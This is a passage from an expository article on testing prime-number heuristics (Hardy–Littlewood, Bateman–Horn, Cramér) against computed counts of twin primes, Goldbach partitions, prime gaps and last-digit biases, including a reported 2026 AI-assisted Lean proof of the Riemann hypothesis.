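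| Sample starts at | Gaps listed | Twin prime pairs | Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1,000,000,000 | 28,667,923 | 28,670,463 | 0.009% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 1,000,000,000 | 11,464,673 | 11,468,185 | 0.03% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 100,000,000 | 572,885 | 573,409 | 0.09% |
| 10²⁰⁰ | 10,000,000 | 28,652 | 28,670 | 0.06% |
| 10⁴⁰⁰ | 5,000,000 | 6,997 | 7,167 | 2.4% |
| 10⁶⁰⁰ | 5,000,000 | 4,734 | 4,778 | 0.9% |

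The relative errors grow because testing larger numbers takes longer, which forced Dubner to use smaller samples. A billion gaps took two hours at 10²⁰ and 82 hours at 10⁵⁰. The 32 samples from 10²⁰ to 10⁵⁵ contain about 556 million pairs, 0.005% more than predicted. At 10⁶⁰⁰ the test is too weak to detect a 1% error in the constant.

Dubner did not prove that the listed numbers were prime. A sieve removed every number with a factor below a billion, and the rest had to pass the Fermat test, which every prime passes but very few composites do. When Dubner tested two trillion odd numbers near 10¹⁹, 17 composites passed. At that rate, the 23 billion odd numbers in the sample at 10²⁰ would produce 0.2 false primes, and fewer after the sieve.

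### Goldbach partitions

Jones and Zvonkin report that 10⁹ is the sum of two primes in 2,274,205 ways, if 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 count as the same. The Hardy–Littlewood formula in integral form predicts about 2,271,850, which is 0.1% too low. Oliveira e Silva has compared the formula with the count for every even number up to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²). When both orders are counted, the largest difference is 40,150 up to 10¹⁰ and 401,900 up to 2⁴⁰. Numbers near 2⁴⁰ have at least about two billion representations, so the error there is at most 0.02%.

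The search for exceptions goes much further. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, using about 782 years of processor time (*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, 2014). *Predicting the size ranking of minimal primes in the generalised Goldbach partitions* (2025) still lists this as the record.

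This record by itself hardly tests the constant. The formula predicts more than a quadrillion partitions for every even number near 4 × 10¹⁸, and the program stopped as soon as it found one. The program recorded the partition it found, which was the *minimal partition*, the one whose smaller prime is as small as possible. That prime never exceeded 9,781. The k-tuple formula (the Hardy–Littlewood formula for patterns of k primes) can predict how often each prime appears as the smaller prime in a minimal partition.

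The prime 7 is the smaller prime in the minimal partition of N when N − 7 is prime but N − 5 and N − 3 are not. To predict how often this happens, we count the primes p = N − 7 for which neither p + 2 nor p + 4 is prime. There are 455,052,510 odd primes up to 10¹⁰, and from these we subtract the prime pairs that differ by 2 and those that differ by 4. The formula predicts the same number of each, 27,411,417, because neither 2 nor 4 has an odd prime factor. Subtracting both removes p = 3 twice, since 5 and 7 are both prime, so we add 1 back and get 400,229,677. *Checking the Goldbach conjecture on a vector computer* (Granville, van de Lune and te Riele, 1989) gives the actual number as 400,229,833.

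Larger primes involve more smaller primes that must fail, and the sums include triples, quadruples and so on. Granville and colleagues proved, assuming the k-tuple conjecture, that the corrections for pairs dominate when N is large enough. The number of even N up to x with smaller prime q is then about

$$\pi(x) - 2C_2\,E(q)\,\frac{x}{(\log x)^2},$$

where E(q) adds up, over every odd prime r below q, the product of (p − 1)/(p − 2) for the odd primes p that divide q − r. A prime with a larger E(q) should therefore appear less often. They compared each of the first 100 odd primes with the next one, and this rule correctly identified the more common of the two in 87 out of 99 cases.

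The simplified formula is useless for estimating the counts themselves at 10¹⁰. From q = 43 upwards it often gives a negative number, because it omits the terms for triples and larger patterns, which are still large. The k-tuple prediction includes those terms, so this failure is not evidence against the conjecture. Oliveira e Silva later calculated all the relevant constants for every odd prime below 250. Using these, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found excellent agreement between the predictions and the counts up to 4 × 10¹⁸, with errors of roughly square-root size.

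### Gaps between consecutive primes

The same data can be used to test how often each gap occurs between consecutive primes, again by subtraction. If p and p + 6 are prime, they are consecutive only when p + 2 and p + 4 are both composite. Below a billion there are 6,849,047 pairs that differ by 6. The patterns (0, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 6) each have the constant 2.858, so the formula predicts about 380,000 triples of each kind. Subtracting both kinds leaves about 6.09 million gaps of length 6.

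Oliveira e Silva and Siegfried Herzog calculated the constants for every even gap below 214, according to Oliveira e Silva's *Gaps between consecutive primes*. Up to 4 × 10¹⁸, the gap counts match their predictions about as well as the counts of Goldbach partitions match theirs. The effect of the local factors is visible in the gap counts, since gaps that are multiples of 6 are more common than their neighbours, and multiples of 30 and 210 are more common still.

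The most common gap over this range is 6. The formula predicts that 30 will overtake it near 1.74 × 10³⁵, and that 210 will overtake 30 near 10⁴²⁵. These larger gaps have larger constants for pairs, but primes that far apart are more likely to have another prime between them. That effect weakens as primes thin out. No full count will reach 10³⁵, so these predictions depend on the constants that the smaller counts support.

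*Eratosthenes sieve supports the k-tuple conjecture* (2025) also tests patterns of more than two primes. It follows patterns of consecutive gaps through successive stages of the sieve and compares their relative frequencies there with counts among the primes. The comparison covers patterns of three consecutive gaps in 35 intervals, all below about 1.3 × 10⁹. The agreement is only to first order, so the paper adds little to the precision of the earlier counts, but it is useful because it obtains the same relative frequencies by following the sieve itself.

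### Polynomials

Tests of the Bateman–Horn formula cannot reach as far, because polynomial values soon become very large. But these tests cover constants with quite different local factors.

| Numbers that must be prime | n up to | Actual count | Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n and 2n + 1 | 10¹⁴ | 132,822,315,652 | 132,822,400,531 | 0.00006% |
| n and n² + n + 1 | 10¹¹ | 129,294,308 | 129,297,408 | 0.002% |
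| n² + 1 | 10⁹ | 34,900,213 | 34,903,256 | 0.009% |
| 32n² + 20n + 1 | 10⁸ | 12,357,532 | 12,362,961 | 0.04% |
| 200n² + 230n + 61 | 10⁸ | 14,057,558 | 14,050,339 | 0.05% |
| 648n² + 162n + 1 | 10⁸ | 13,129,138 | 13,129,744 | 0.005% |

Bateman and Horn tested the pattern n, n² + n + 1 on the ILLIAC. They found 776 examples below 113,000, where their formula predicts about 794, an error of 2%. Jones and Zvonkin returned to this pattern in *Groups of prime degree and the Bateman–Horn Conjecture* (2023) because n² + n + 1 is a short geometric series, and primes of this form are the sizes of certain sets that symmetry groups act on. Their colleague Jean Bétréma extended the count almost a million-fold, and the error fell to 0.002%. The test is weak for rarer patterns. For example, Jones and Zvonkin found 252 primes p up to about 31,600 for which 1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴ is also prime, where the formula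 predicts 247.

The last three polynomials in the table are among twenty that Jones and Zvonkin tested for their work on block designs. Some of the twenty have the same constant because they share a leading coefficient and local factors. For example, the formula predicts 14,050,339 primes, to the nearest whole number, for each of four polynomials that begin with 200n². The actual counts are 14,052,016, 14,049,951, 14,057,558 and 14,049,868. Across all twenty, the largest relative error is 0.05%, and the prediction is too high for ten and too low for ten. If the recipe for the constant were biased, the errors would be more likely to be in the same direction.

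These predictions use Li's form, which accounts for the leading coefficient. For 648n² + 162n + 1, the original Bateman–Horn form is off by 18.7%. Jones and Zvonkin calculated that the error would still be about 2% at n = 10⁷⁰, so we would learn very little about the constant by testing the original form against counts.

The constants are another source of error. Jones and Zvonkin computed them using only the primes up to 10⁸, so part of the difference between prediction and count may come from the missing factors rather than the conjecture. They identified primes with the Rabin–Miller test, which a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4 per round, or less than 10⁻³⁰ over 50 independent rounds.

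Rivin computed the constants of thousands of randomly chosen polynomials to test whether their average is 1. If it is, the independent guess is right on average over polynomials, even though it is badly wrong for many individual ones.

### Cases where mathematicians have proved the constant

Counts can test a formula only over a finite range, but for some patterns, mathematicians have proved that the predicted constant is right in the limit.

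The simplest case is a single polynomial of degree 1, such as 10n + 7. Neither 2 nor 5 divides 10n + 7, so the local factors at those primes are 2 and 5/4. Every other local factor is 1, so the constant is 5/2. This means a number that ends in 7 is two and a half times as likely to be prime as a random number of the same size. De la Vallée Poussin proved this in 1896, along with the corresponding result for every other progression that can contain infinitely many primes.

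In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number N is the sum of three primes. He also proved a formula for the number of ways to write N as such a sum. Hardy and Littlewood had obtained the same formula in 1923, but their proof assumed an unproved hypothesis related to the Riemann hypothesis.

The constant comes from the usual recipe, applied to two random numbers a and b and the third number N − a − b. If a prime p divides N, there are (p − 1)(p − 2) safe pairs of remainders out of p². If not, there are p² − 3p + 3. The local factors are

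$$1-\frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\ \text{ if } p \text{ divides } N,\qquad 1+\frac{1}{(p-1)^3}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

At p = 3 the factor is 3/4 when 3 divides N and 9/8 when it does not, so an odd multiple of 3 has about two-thirds as many representations as a sum of three primes as other odd numbers of similar size. At p = 2 the factor is 0 when N is even, because three odd primes cannot add up to an even number. Vinogradov's theorem confirms all these factors.

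Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had already shown this for odd numbers up to 8.37 × 10²⁶ by combining their computer search of even numbers with a theorem about how close together primes must be. The theorem guarantees that some prime lies less than 4 × 10¹⁸ below each odd number in that range, and subtracting that prime leaves an even number that the search has checked.

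Ben Green, Terence Tao and Tamar Ziegler completed a much more general proof in 2012. It covers patterns of linear expressions in two or more variables, as long as no two expressions have variable parts that are multiples of each other. An example is four primes in arithmetic progression, n, n + d, n + 2d and n + 3d.

For p = 2, n must be odd and d even. This has probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 for four unrelated numbers all being odd, so the local factor is 4. For p = 3, d must be a multiple of 3, because otherwise one of the first three terms would be a multiple of 3. The local factor is 9/8. Every larger prime contributes 1 − (3p − 1)/(p − 1)³. With all four terms at most x, the number of progressions is asymptotically about 0.476x²/(log x)⁴, as Hardy and Littlewood's approach predicts.

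Some theorems also cover nonlinear expressions in two variables. John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved the expected count for primes of the form a² + b⁴ in 1998, and Roger Heath-Brown did the same for a³ + 2b³ in 2001.

### What remains open

Twin primes fall outside the theorem of Green, Tao and Ziegler because n and n + 2 have the same variable part. With only one variable, errors in the predicted count cannot average out. Averaging over the gap partly avoids this difficulty. Kaisa Matomäki, Maksym Radziwiłł and Tao proved that for almost all even numbers h up to x^0.25, the number of primes p up to x for which p + h is also prime matches the Hardy–Littlewood prediction, with the proportion of exceptions tending to zero as x grows. This strongly supports the recipe for the constant, since the local factors vary with h, but any particular h, including 2, could still be an exception.

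Goldbach's conjecture has a similar status. For almost all even numbers, the number of representations as a sum of two primes is close to the prediction. *Predicting the size ranking of minimal primes in the generalised Goldbach partitions* cites Lu's 2010 result that the number of even integers up to x that are not sums of two primes is at most a fixed multiple of x^0.879. Nobody has ruled out exceptions beyond 4 × 10¹⁸. Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. This is close to Goldbach's conjecture but does not count sums of two primes.

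Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many Sophie Germain primes, or that n² + 1 or any other one-variable polynomial of degree 2 or more takes infinitely many prime values. The 2026 bounds on prime gaps do not prove the predicted constant for any particular gap. Sieve methods do give upper bounds. In 2004 Jie Wu proved that, for large x, the number of twin prime pairs up to x is at most 3.4 times the prediction. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

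## How to judge the residual

The relative error of the twin prime formula falls from 0.97% at 10⁶ to 0.0000016% at 10¹⁸, where the residual is still about 13 million pairs. The relative error of a random count also falls as the count grows, so this drop is less impressive than it looks. To judge the residual, we need to know how far a random count as large as the twin prime count would typically stray from its average.

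### Dividing by the square root of the count

The *scaled residual* is the residual divided by the square root of the count, which approximates the residual's size in standard deviations. For twin primes up to 10⁶, the residual is 8,169 − 8,248 = −79, so the scaled residual is −79/√8,169 ≈ −0.87.

| Pairs up to | Actual count | Residual | Square root of count | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
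| 10⁶ | 8,169 | −79 | 90.4 | −0.87 |
| 10⁸ | 440,312 | −56 | 664 | −0.08 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27,412,679 | +1,262 | 5,236 | +0.24 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,585,220 | +25,353 | 43,250 | +0.59 |
| 10¹⁴ | 135,780,321,665 | +56,771 | 368,484 | +0.15 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,177,209,242,304 | +750,443 | 1,084,993 | +0.69 |
| 10¹⁸ | 808,675,888,577,436 | −12,916,170 | 28,437,228 | −0.45 |

If twin primes were a random set with the predicted density, the scaled residual would lie between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time and between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. All seven values in the table lie between −1 and 1.

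A wrong formula is easy to spot on this scale. Without the factor of 1.32, the prediction at 10¹⁰ has a scaled residual of 1,270. The leading-order form has the right constant but uses the density at the end of the range for the whole range, and its scaled residual is 479. If an error shifts the count by a fixed proportion ε, the scaled residual is about ε times the square root of the count, so detecting the error at three standard deviations takes about 9/ε² events. An error of 0.01% would take 900 million twin prime pairs to detect, and there are more than twice as many below 10¹².

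Korevaar and te Riele (2009), in *Average prime-pair counting formula*, counted the pairs of primes up to 10¹² that differ by each even number up to 5,000. They list individual counts for fourteen of these gaps (the even numbers up to 24, plus 30 and 210). The largest scaled residual among the fourteen is +1.6, for pairs that differ by 6, where the count is 3,741,217,498 and the prediction is 3,741,119,734. Eleven of the fourteen residuals lie between −1 and 1, and the root mean square of all fourteen is 0.77. With independent random sets, about nine or ten would lie in that range and the root mean square would be near 1, so the scatter is about what we would expect by chance, or slightly less.

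If we follow a random count as it grows, the residual will sometimes be much larger than one standard deviation. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest excursions are about √(2t log log t) for a count of t, or 2.7 standard deviations at t = 10¹⁵.

The errors that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found for prime gaps and minimal Goldbach partitions up to 4 × 10¹⁸ are consistent with this. They appear to be at most a constant multiple of √(t log log t), where t is the true count. But this bound is hard to distinguish from a constant multiple of √t in these data, because √(log log t) grows only from 1.62 at t = 10⁶ to 1.92 at t = 10¹⁷.

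### Runs of the same sign

Residuals of reasonable size can still form a suspicious pattern, but long runs of the same sign are normal even for random sets. The counts up to x and up to 2x have about half their pairs in common, so neighbouring entries in a table tend to have residuals of the same sign.

Korevaar and te Riele examined the sign of the residual in Nicely's table of twin primes, which then reached 10¹⁶, and found 16 sign changes, the last between 7.5 × 10¹³ and 7.6 × 10¹³. From there to the end of the table, the actual count stays above the prediction while the number of pairs grows about a hundredfold. A random walk, which is a running total of random steps, has its last sign change this early about 6% of the time. The run is unusual but not alarming, and by 10¹⁸ the count is below the prediction again.

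Marek Wolf checked every twin prime up to 2⁴², or about 4.4 × 10¹², and found that the residual changes sign 90,355 times. The first change is at the pair that starts with 1,369,391. None occur between 2²² and 2²⁵, between 2²⁸ and 2³¹, or between 2³⁷ and 2³⁹. Random walks behave similarly, crossing zero many times in quick succession and then staying on one side for a long time.

### All primes and the Riemann hypothesis

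For the count of all primes, by contrast, the scaled residual against li(x) is −0.46 at 10⁶, −0.24 at 10⁹ and −0.20 at 10¹². All three values are negative, and they get closer to zero as x grows.

The negative sign comes from the squares of primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that li(x) approximates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of prime squares, a third of the number of prime cubes, and so on. The primes alone should therefore fall short of li(x) by about half the number of primes up to √x, or ½ li(√x). At 10¹² this is 39,314, and the actual shortfall is 38,263. The remaining difference of 1,051 has a scaled value of only 0.005. (The shortfall is not permanent, since J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the prime count overtakes li(x) infinitely often.)

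Riemann's formula also describes what is left after this correction:

$$\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)\approx-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{li}(\sqrt{x})-\sum_\rho \mathrm{li}(x^{\rho})$$

The sum runs over the complex zeros ρ of the Riemann zeta function, the points with real part between 0 and 1 at which the function equals zero. Each zero contributes a term that oscillates as x grows, with a height of roughly x^β/(|ρ| log x), where β is the real part of ρ.

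The zeros lie symmetrically around the line with real part ½. If any are off the line, some have a larger real part and produce waves that grow faster than √x. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave 10¹⁰ times as high at x = 10¹⁰⁰ as a similar zero on the line.

The *Riemann hypothesis* is that all these zeros have real part ½. It is equivalent to the residual of li(x) being at most a constant times √x log x, which is close to √x in size.

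On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step of a proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further successful checks and describes a shorter proof of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau posted on 25 November with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic.

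A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The quasi-Riemann hypothesis bounds the residual by x raised to a fixed power less than 1, but that power may be greater than 1/2.

### What the proof covers

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to count primes by their remainder on division by a number q. Let φ(q) be the number of remainders that share no factor with q other than 1. For each of these remainders, the number of primes up to x with that remainder is li(x)/φ(q), with an error that is eventually smaller than x^(½+ε) for every ε > 0.

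Among the first million primes, 499,829 leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and 500,170 leave remainder 2 (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016, *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*). The expected count is 500,000 for each, so the scaled residuals are about −0.24 and +0.24.

Even here there is a small pattern, known as Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave remainder 2 on division by 3 are usually slightly ahead of those that leave remainder 1, again because of prime squares, which all leave remainder 1 except for 9.

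The proof also settles the weaker form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Hardy and Littlewood had to assume for their formula for sums of three primes.

The proof does not cover the residual for twin primes. *Primes in short intervals* (Montgomery and Soundararajan, 2004) hypothesizes that the error in the Hardy–Littlewood count for patterns of k primes is at most about x^(½+ε). The case k = 1 is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Twin primes belong to the case k = 2, which is still open. Proving it would prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the predicted count grows faster than the permitted error.

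Korevaar and te Riele's counts make a residual of this size plausible for every even gap. They could not find a counterpart of Riemann's formula for any single gap, but they did find one for the average over many gaps. Let li₂(y) be the integral of 1/(log t)² from 2 to y. Their heuristic formula for the average residual is

$$-\bigl(1+T(x)\bigr)\,\mathrm{li}_2(\sqrt{x}),\qquad T(x)=\sum_\rho\frac{x^{\rho-1/2}}{\rho}.$$

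At x = 10¹², T(x) is −0.04 and li₂(√x) is 6,247, so the formula predicts an average residual of about −6,000. The actual average over the 2,500 even gaps up to 5,000 is about −6,800. At 10¹⁰, the prediction is −547 and the actual average is −692.

The zeros appear in this average because adding up pairs over all gaps up to 5,000 counts, for each prime, the primes among the next 5,000 integers. That total depends on how evenly the primes are spread.

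The residuals of individual gaps are much larger than the average. At 10¹² they include +25,353 for a gap of 2, +97,764 for a gap of 6 and −57,028 for a gap of 14. The systematic part is too small to see in any single gap.

### Primes are more regular than a random set

*Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014) shows that Cramér's model, which treats the primes as independent random events, greatly overestimates the fluctuations in the prime count.

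Counting each prime p as log p instead of 1 makes the calculation easier, because the expected total up to x is then x. The usual total, ψ(x), also includes powers of primes. In Cramér's model, the typical difference between this total and x is about √(x log x), which is 4.8√x at x = 10¹⁰. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the average of (ψ(x) − x)² up to X is at most a constant times X, so the typical difference is at most of order √x, without the factor of √(log x).

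A zero of the zeta function at height γ above the real axis adds a wave of height about 2√x/γ to ψ(x) − x. The zeros get closer together as γ increases, but slowly enough that the sum of 1/γ² still converges. If no zero is repeated, the average of (ψ(x) − x)²/x on a logarithmic scale is about 0.046, so the typical difference is only about 0.21√x.

Cramér had proved an equivalent result in 1920, about fifteen years before he published the model. János Pintz pointed out the contradiction in his 2007 paper *Cramér vs. Cramér*.

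Brent also compared the model with actual counts by dividing the square of the residual by its expected value under the model. If the model is right, this ratio should average about 1. For primes, it falls from 0.2 at 100 to 0.005 at 10⁸. For twin primes, it varies between 0.02 and 1.85 over the same range, with an average of 0.77. Brent calls the evidence on twin primes inconclusive, but nobody knows of anything like the zeros of the zeta function that would limit their fluctuations.

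### Variance in short intervals

Cramér's model also misjudges how much the number of primes varies from one interval to the next. Suppose we take intervals of length H at random places below N and again count each prime p as log p. In the model, a number n contributes log n with probability 1/log n and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has mean 1 and variance log n − 1. The total over the interval therefore has mean H and variance about H log N.

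For the real primes, Montgomery and Soundararajan expect a variance of about H log(N/H) instead. The difference comes from the Hardy–Littlewood constants for pairs of primes. The variance is the average square of the total, minus H². Squaring the total produces two kinds of products:

- Each prime multiplied by itself contributes about H log N altogether, as in Cramér's model.
- Two different primes at a distance k from each other can occupy H − k positions in the interval, in either order. If S(k) is the Hardy–Littlewood constant for the gap k, these products contribute twice the sum of (H − k)S(k).

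If S(k) were 1 for every k, the second contribution would be almost exactly H² and would cancel the H² that we subtract. The constants do average 1 in the long run, but they fall slightly short over any finite range:

$$2\sum_{k=1}^{H}(H-k)\,S(k)\approx H^2-H\log H-1.415\,H$$

The variance is therefore about H log N − H log H = H log(N/H). If H = N^α, this is 1 − α times the model's variance, or half of it when H = √N.

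Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Beyond pair correlation*, tested this case with N = 10¹⁰ and H = 10⁵.

| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's model, H log N | 2,303,000 | 1,517 |
| H log(N/H) | 1,151,000 | 1,073 |
| H log(N/H) − 2.415H | 909,800 | 954 |
| Measured | 906,600 | 952 |

The measured variance was well below even the smaller prediction, which surprised them. They then worked out the next term in the formula, −2.415H, which brought the prediction within 0.4% of the measurement. Part of this term is the −1.415H in the sum above. The remaining −H comes from the products of primes with themselves, because the average of log x over all x up to N is log N − 1. An interval of 100,000 numbers near 10¹⁰ contains about 4,340 primes, with a standard deviation of about 41 instead of the model's 66.

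Intuitively, counts of real primes vary less than Cramér's model predicts because the multiples of small primes are evenly spaced. Any interval of length H contains H/p multiples of p, give or take one. Removing these multiples adds hardly any randomness when p is much smaller than H, but Cramér's model treats the whole process as random. The longer the interval, the more primes this applies to. In intervals only a few multiples of log N long, the model's variance is approximately correct.

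Montgomery and Soundararajan derived their prediction by assuming the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with a strong bound on its error, so the prediction is unproven. They also expect the totals to be normally distributed. De la Bretèche and Fiorilli (2020), in *On a conjecture of Montgomery and Soundararajan*, proved lower bounds for weighted averages of even powers of the deviations, and these agree with that conjecture. *Odd moments in the distribution of primes* (2021) studies the smaller corrections to the normal distribution. In the test with N = 10¹⁰, the average fourth power of the deviations was 3.04 times the square of the variance, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

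Daniel Goldston and Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the variance formula is equivalent to a strong form of the *pair correlation conjecture*, which describes the spacing between zeros of the zeta function. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes this equivalence unconditional, but it does not prove the pair correlation conjecture, so it does not settle whether the variance formula holds.

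Brent found the same regularity with a different test. He divided the ten million numbers from 10¹⁰ onwards into 1,000 bins and compared the number of primes in each bin with the expected number. A random set would have counts this close to the expected values with a probability of only 8.7 × 10⁻³¹. For twin primes the probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so they are also more regular than a random set, but the effect is much weaker. These discrepancies affect typical intervals, unlike the rare exceptions that Helmut Maier discovered in 1985.

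### Consecutive primes avoid repeating a last digit

Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are about equally common. If the last digits of consecutive primes were independent, each of the 16 possible pairs of digits would occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan list the actual counts:

| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
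|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

Chance would typically produce an error of about 2,500, the square root of the expected count of 6.25 million. The count of primes ending in 1 that are followed by another prime ending in 1 is too low by 1,626,958, about 650 times the chance error. Overall, the last digit repeats 18.1% of the time instead of the expected 25%.

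This does not appear in the individual digits. Each row of the table adds up to 25 million with an error of at most 563, about a tenth of the square root of 25 million. The generalised Riemann hypothesis limits the errors in these row totals, but it gives no information about how often one digit follows another.

C.-M. Ko published counts showing the bias in 2002, and in 2011 Avner Ash and colleagues began to explain it with the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Their expression was a large sum of constants, and it was unclear whether the 16 pairs would become equally common in the long run.

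One possible explanation is that after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come up before the next number ending in 1. We can estimate this effect by assuming that numbers with these endings are prime independently, each with a probability of about 12%, the average over this range. The next prime would then end in 3 about 7.5 million times, in 7 about 6.6 million times, in 9 about 5.8 million times and in 1 about 5.1 million times.

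This accounts for much, but not all, of the shortage of repeats. It is also wrong by almost a million for 1 followed by 7, because it ignores the extra frequency of gaps of 6. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan point out that the effect shrinks faster than the bias they predict, so it cannot be the main cause for large x.

### Deriving the bias

Their explanation uses only the Hardy–Littlewood constants. Let L be log x, the average gap between primes near x. To find how often a prime ending in a is followed by one ending in b, we add up the contributions of all gaps h that change the last digit from a to b.

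1. For a given gap h, the chance that n and n + h are both prime is proportional to the product of the local factors for all primes except 2 and 5. The last digits already account for these two. We can call this product S(h).
2. The chance that no other prime lies between n and n + h falls off approximately as e^(−h/L).
3. The frequency of b after a is therefore proportional to the sum of S(h)e^(−h/L) over the gaps h that lead from a to b. If S(h) were always 1, this sum would be about L/10 for every b, so all four digits would be equally likely.
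4. The local factor for a prime p is p/(p − 1) if p divides h, and otherwise slightly below 1. It averages 1 over a full cycle of p gaps. If a and b differ, the high and low values nearly balance.
5. If a and b are the same, the gaps are 10, 20, 30 and so on. A balanced cycle would have to include the gap 0, which every prime divides, so its constant would be the largest of all. Counting only the primes that matter for gaps of size L, it is about 0.4 log L. But a gap of 0 is impossible, so the remaining gaps fall short by this amount. Positive and negative gaps are mirror images, so half the shortfall, 0.2 log L, belongs to the positive ones.
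6. Compared with the main part L/10, the digit a loses a proportion of 2(log L)/L. Some prime must come next, so the lost share is spread equally over all four digits. This gives each of them back ½(log L)/L.

The repeated digit ends up with a net loss of 3/2 (log L)/L, and each of the other three gains ½(log L)/L. Since L = log x, the predicted counts are

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{16}\left(1-\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\log x}{\log x}\right)\ \text{for a repeat},\qquad \frac{\pi(x)}{16}\left(1+\frac12\cdot\frac{\log\log x}{\log x}\right)\ \text{otherwise}.$$

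Steps 4 and 5 are a shortcut, but Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's full calculation gives the same coefficient of 0.2. It also gives smaller terms proportional to 1/log x, which differ between pairs of digits.

The 100 millionth prime is about 2.04 × 10⁹, where log x is 21.4 and log log x is 3.07. The simple formula predicts 4.91 million for each repeat and 6.70 million for each other pair, while the actual averages are 4.53 million and 6.82 million. Including the 1/log x term lowers the prediction for repeats to 4.81 million.

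To get a closer fit, Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan evaluated their formula as an integral, without the simplifications. The table compares the results with some of the counts up to 10¹². If all the counts were equal, each would be 2.350 billion.

| Last digits | Actual count (billions) | Prediction (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1.848 | 1.863 |
| 1, then 3 | 2.706 | 2.717 |
| 1, then 7 | 2.704 | 2.682 |
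| 1, then 9 | 2.145 | 2.141 |
| 7, then 7 | 1.811 | 1.856 |
| 9, then 1 | 2.867 | 2.893 |

The predictions are within 2.5% of the counts, but they still fail the square-root test. For a 1 followed by a 1, the scaled residual is about −350, compared with about −11,700 under the equal-share prediction. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan suspect that their formula omits terms of relative size (log log x/log x)².

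The bias disappears very slowly. Even among the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, the formula with the 1/log x term predicts about 4% fewer repeats than an equal share. Nobody has proved that the 16 pairs become equally common in the limit. The known theorems are much weaker. For example, Daniel Shiu proved that every allowed last digit repeats infinitely often, in runs of any length.

The formula also predicted a reversal. It predicts that a prime ending in 1 is followed more often by a prime ending in 3 than by one ending in 7. Among primes up to x, the opposite holds for every x from 41,231 to 5.076 × 10¹¹. The order switches to the predicted one at about 5.082 × 10¹¹ and stays that way up to 10¹², where the counts end.

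## How to test predictions of extremes and rare events

The twin prime formula is easy to test because a computer can count hundreds of trillions of pairs. Other heuristics predict things that happen only a few times, or once, such as the largest gap between consecutive primes below 10²⁰. We can check those predictions against only a single number or a short list.

### Cramér's conjecture on the largest gaps

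The average gap between primes near x is log x. Cramér estimated the largest gap using a random set that includes each n independently with probability 1/log n.

1. The chance that none of the g numbers after a given member belongs to the set is about (1 − 1/log x)^g, or roughly e^(−g/log x).
2. The set has about x/log x members up to x, so the expected number of gaps longer than g is about (x/log x)e^(−g/log x).
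3. The largest gap should be near the g at which this number falls to 1, which is g = log x (log x − log log x).

For very large x the log log term hardly matters, and the predicted largest gap is about (log x)². The weak form of *Cramér's conjecture* is that gaps between primes up to x never exceed a constant times (log x)². Daniel Shanks conjectured in 1964 that the ratio of the largest gap to (log x)² tends to 1. J. H. Cadwell's 1971 version keeps the log log term, and Banks, Ford and Tao say in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models* (2019) that numerical calculations strongly support it.

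The Hardy–Littlewood formula supports part of this argument. Patrick Gallagher showed that if the formula holds uniformly for patterns of every fixed size, then for any fixed λ, the proportion of gaps at least λ times the average tends to e^(−λ). But the largest known record gap is 40 times the average, so Cramér's conjecture extends the exponential law into a range that Gallagher's theorem does not cover.

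The proven upper and lower bounds on the largest prime gaps are both very far from (log x)². Cramér showed in 1920 that the Riemann hypothesis limits gaps to a constant times √x log x, and the 2026 proof makes that bound unconditional. The bound is still too weak to guarantee a prime between every two consecutive squares, as UBC's *Math 539 Notes* (2025) point out. *Effective short intervals containing primes* (2025) uses the table of record gaps to check a stronger result over the table's range, that there is a prime between x and x + √x for x up to 10²⁰. This is correct except for some values of x below 127.

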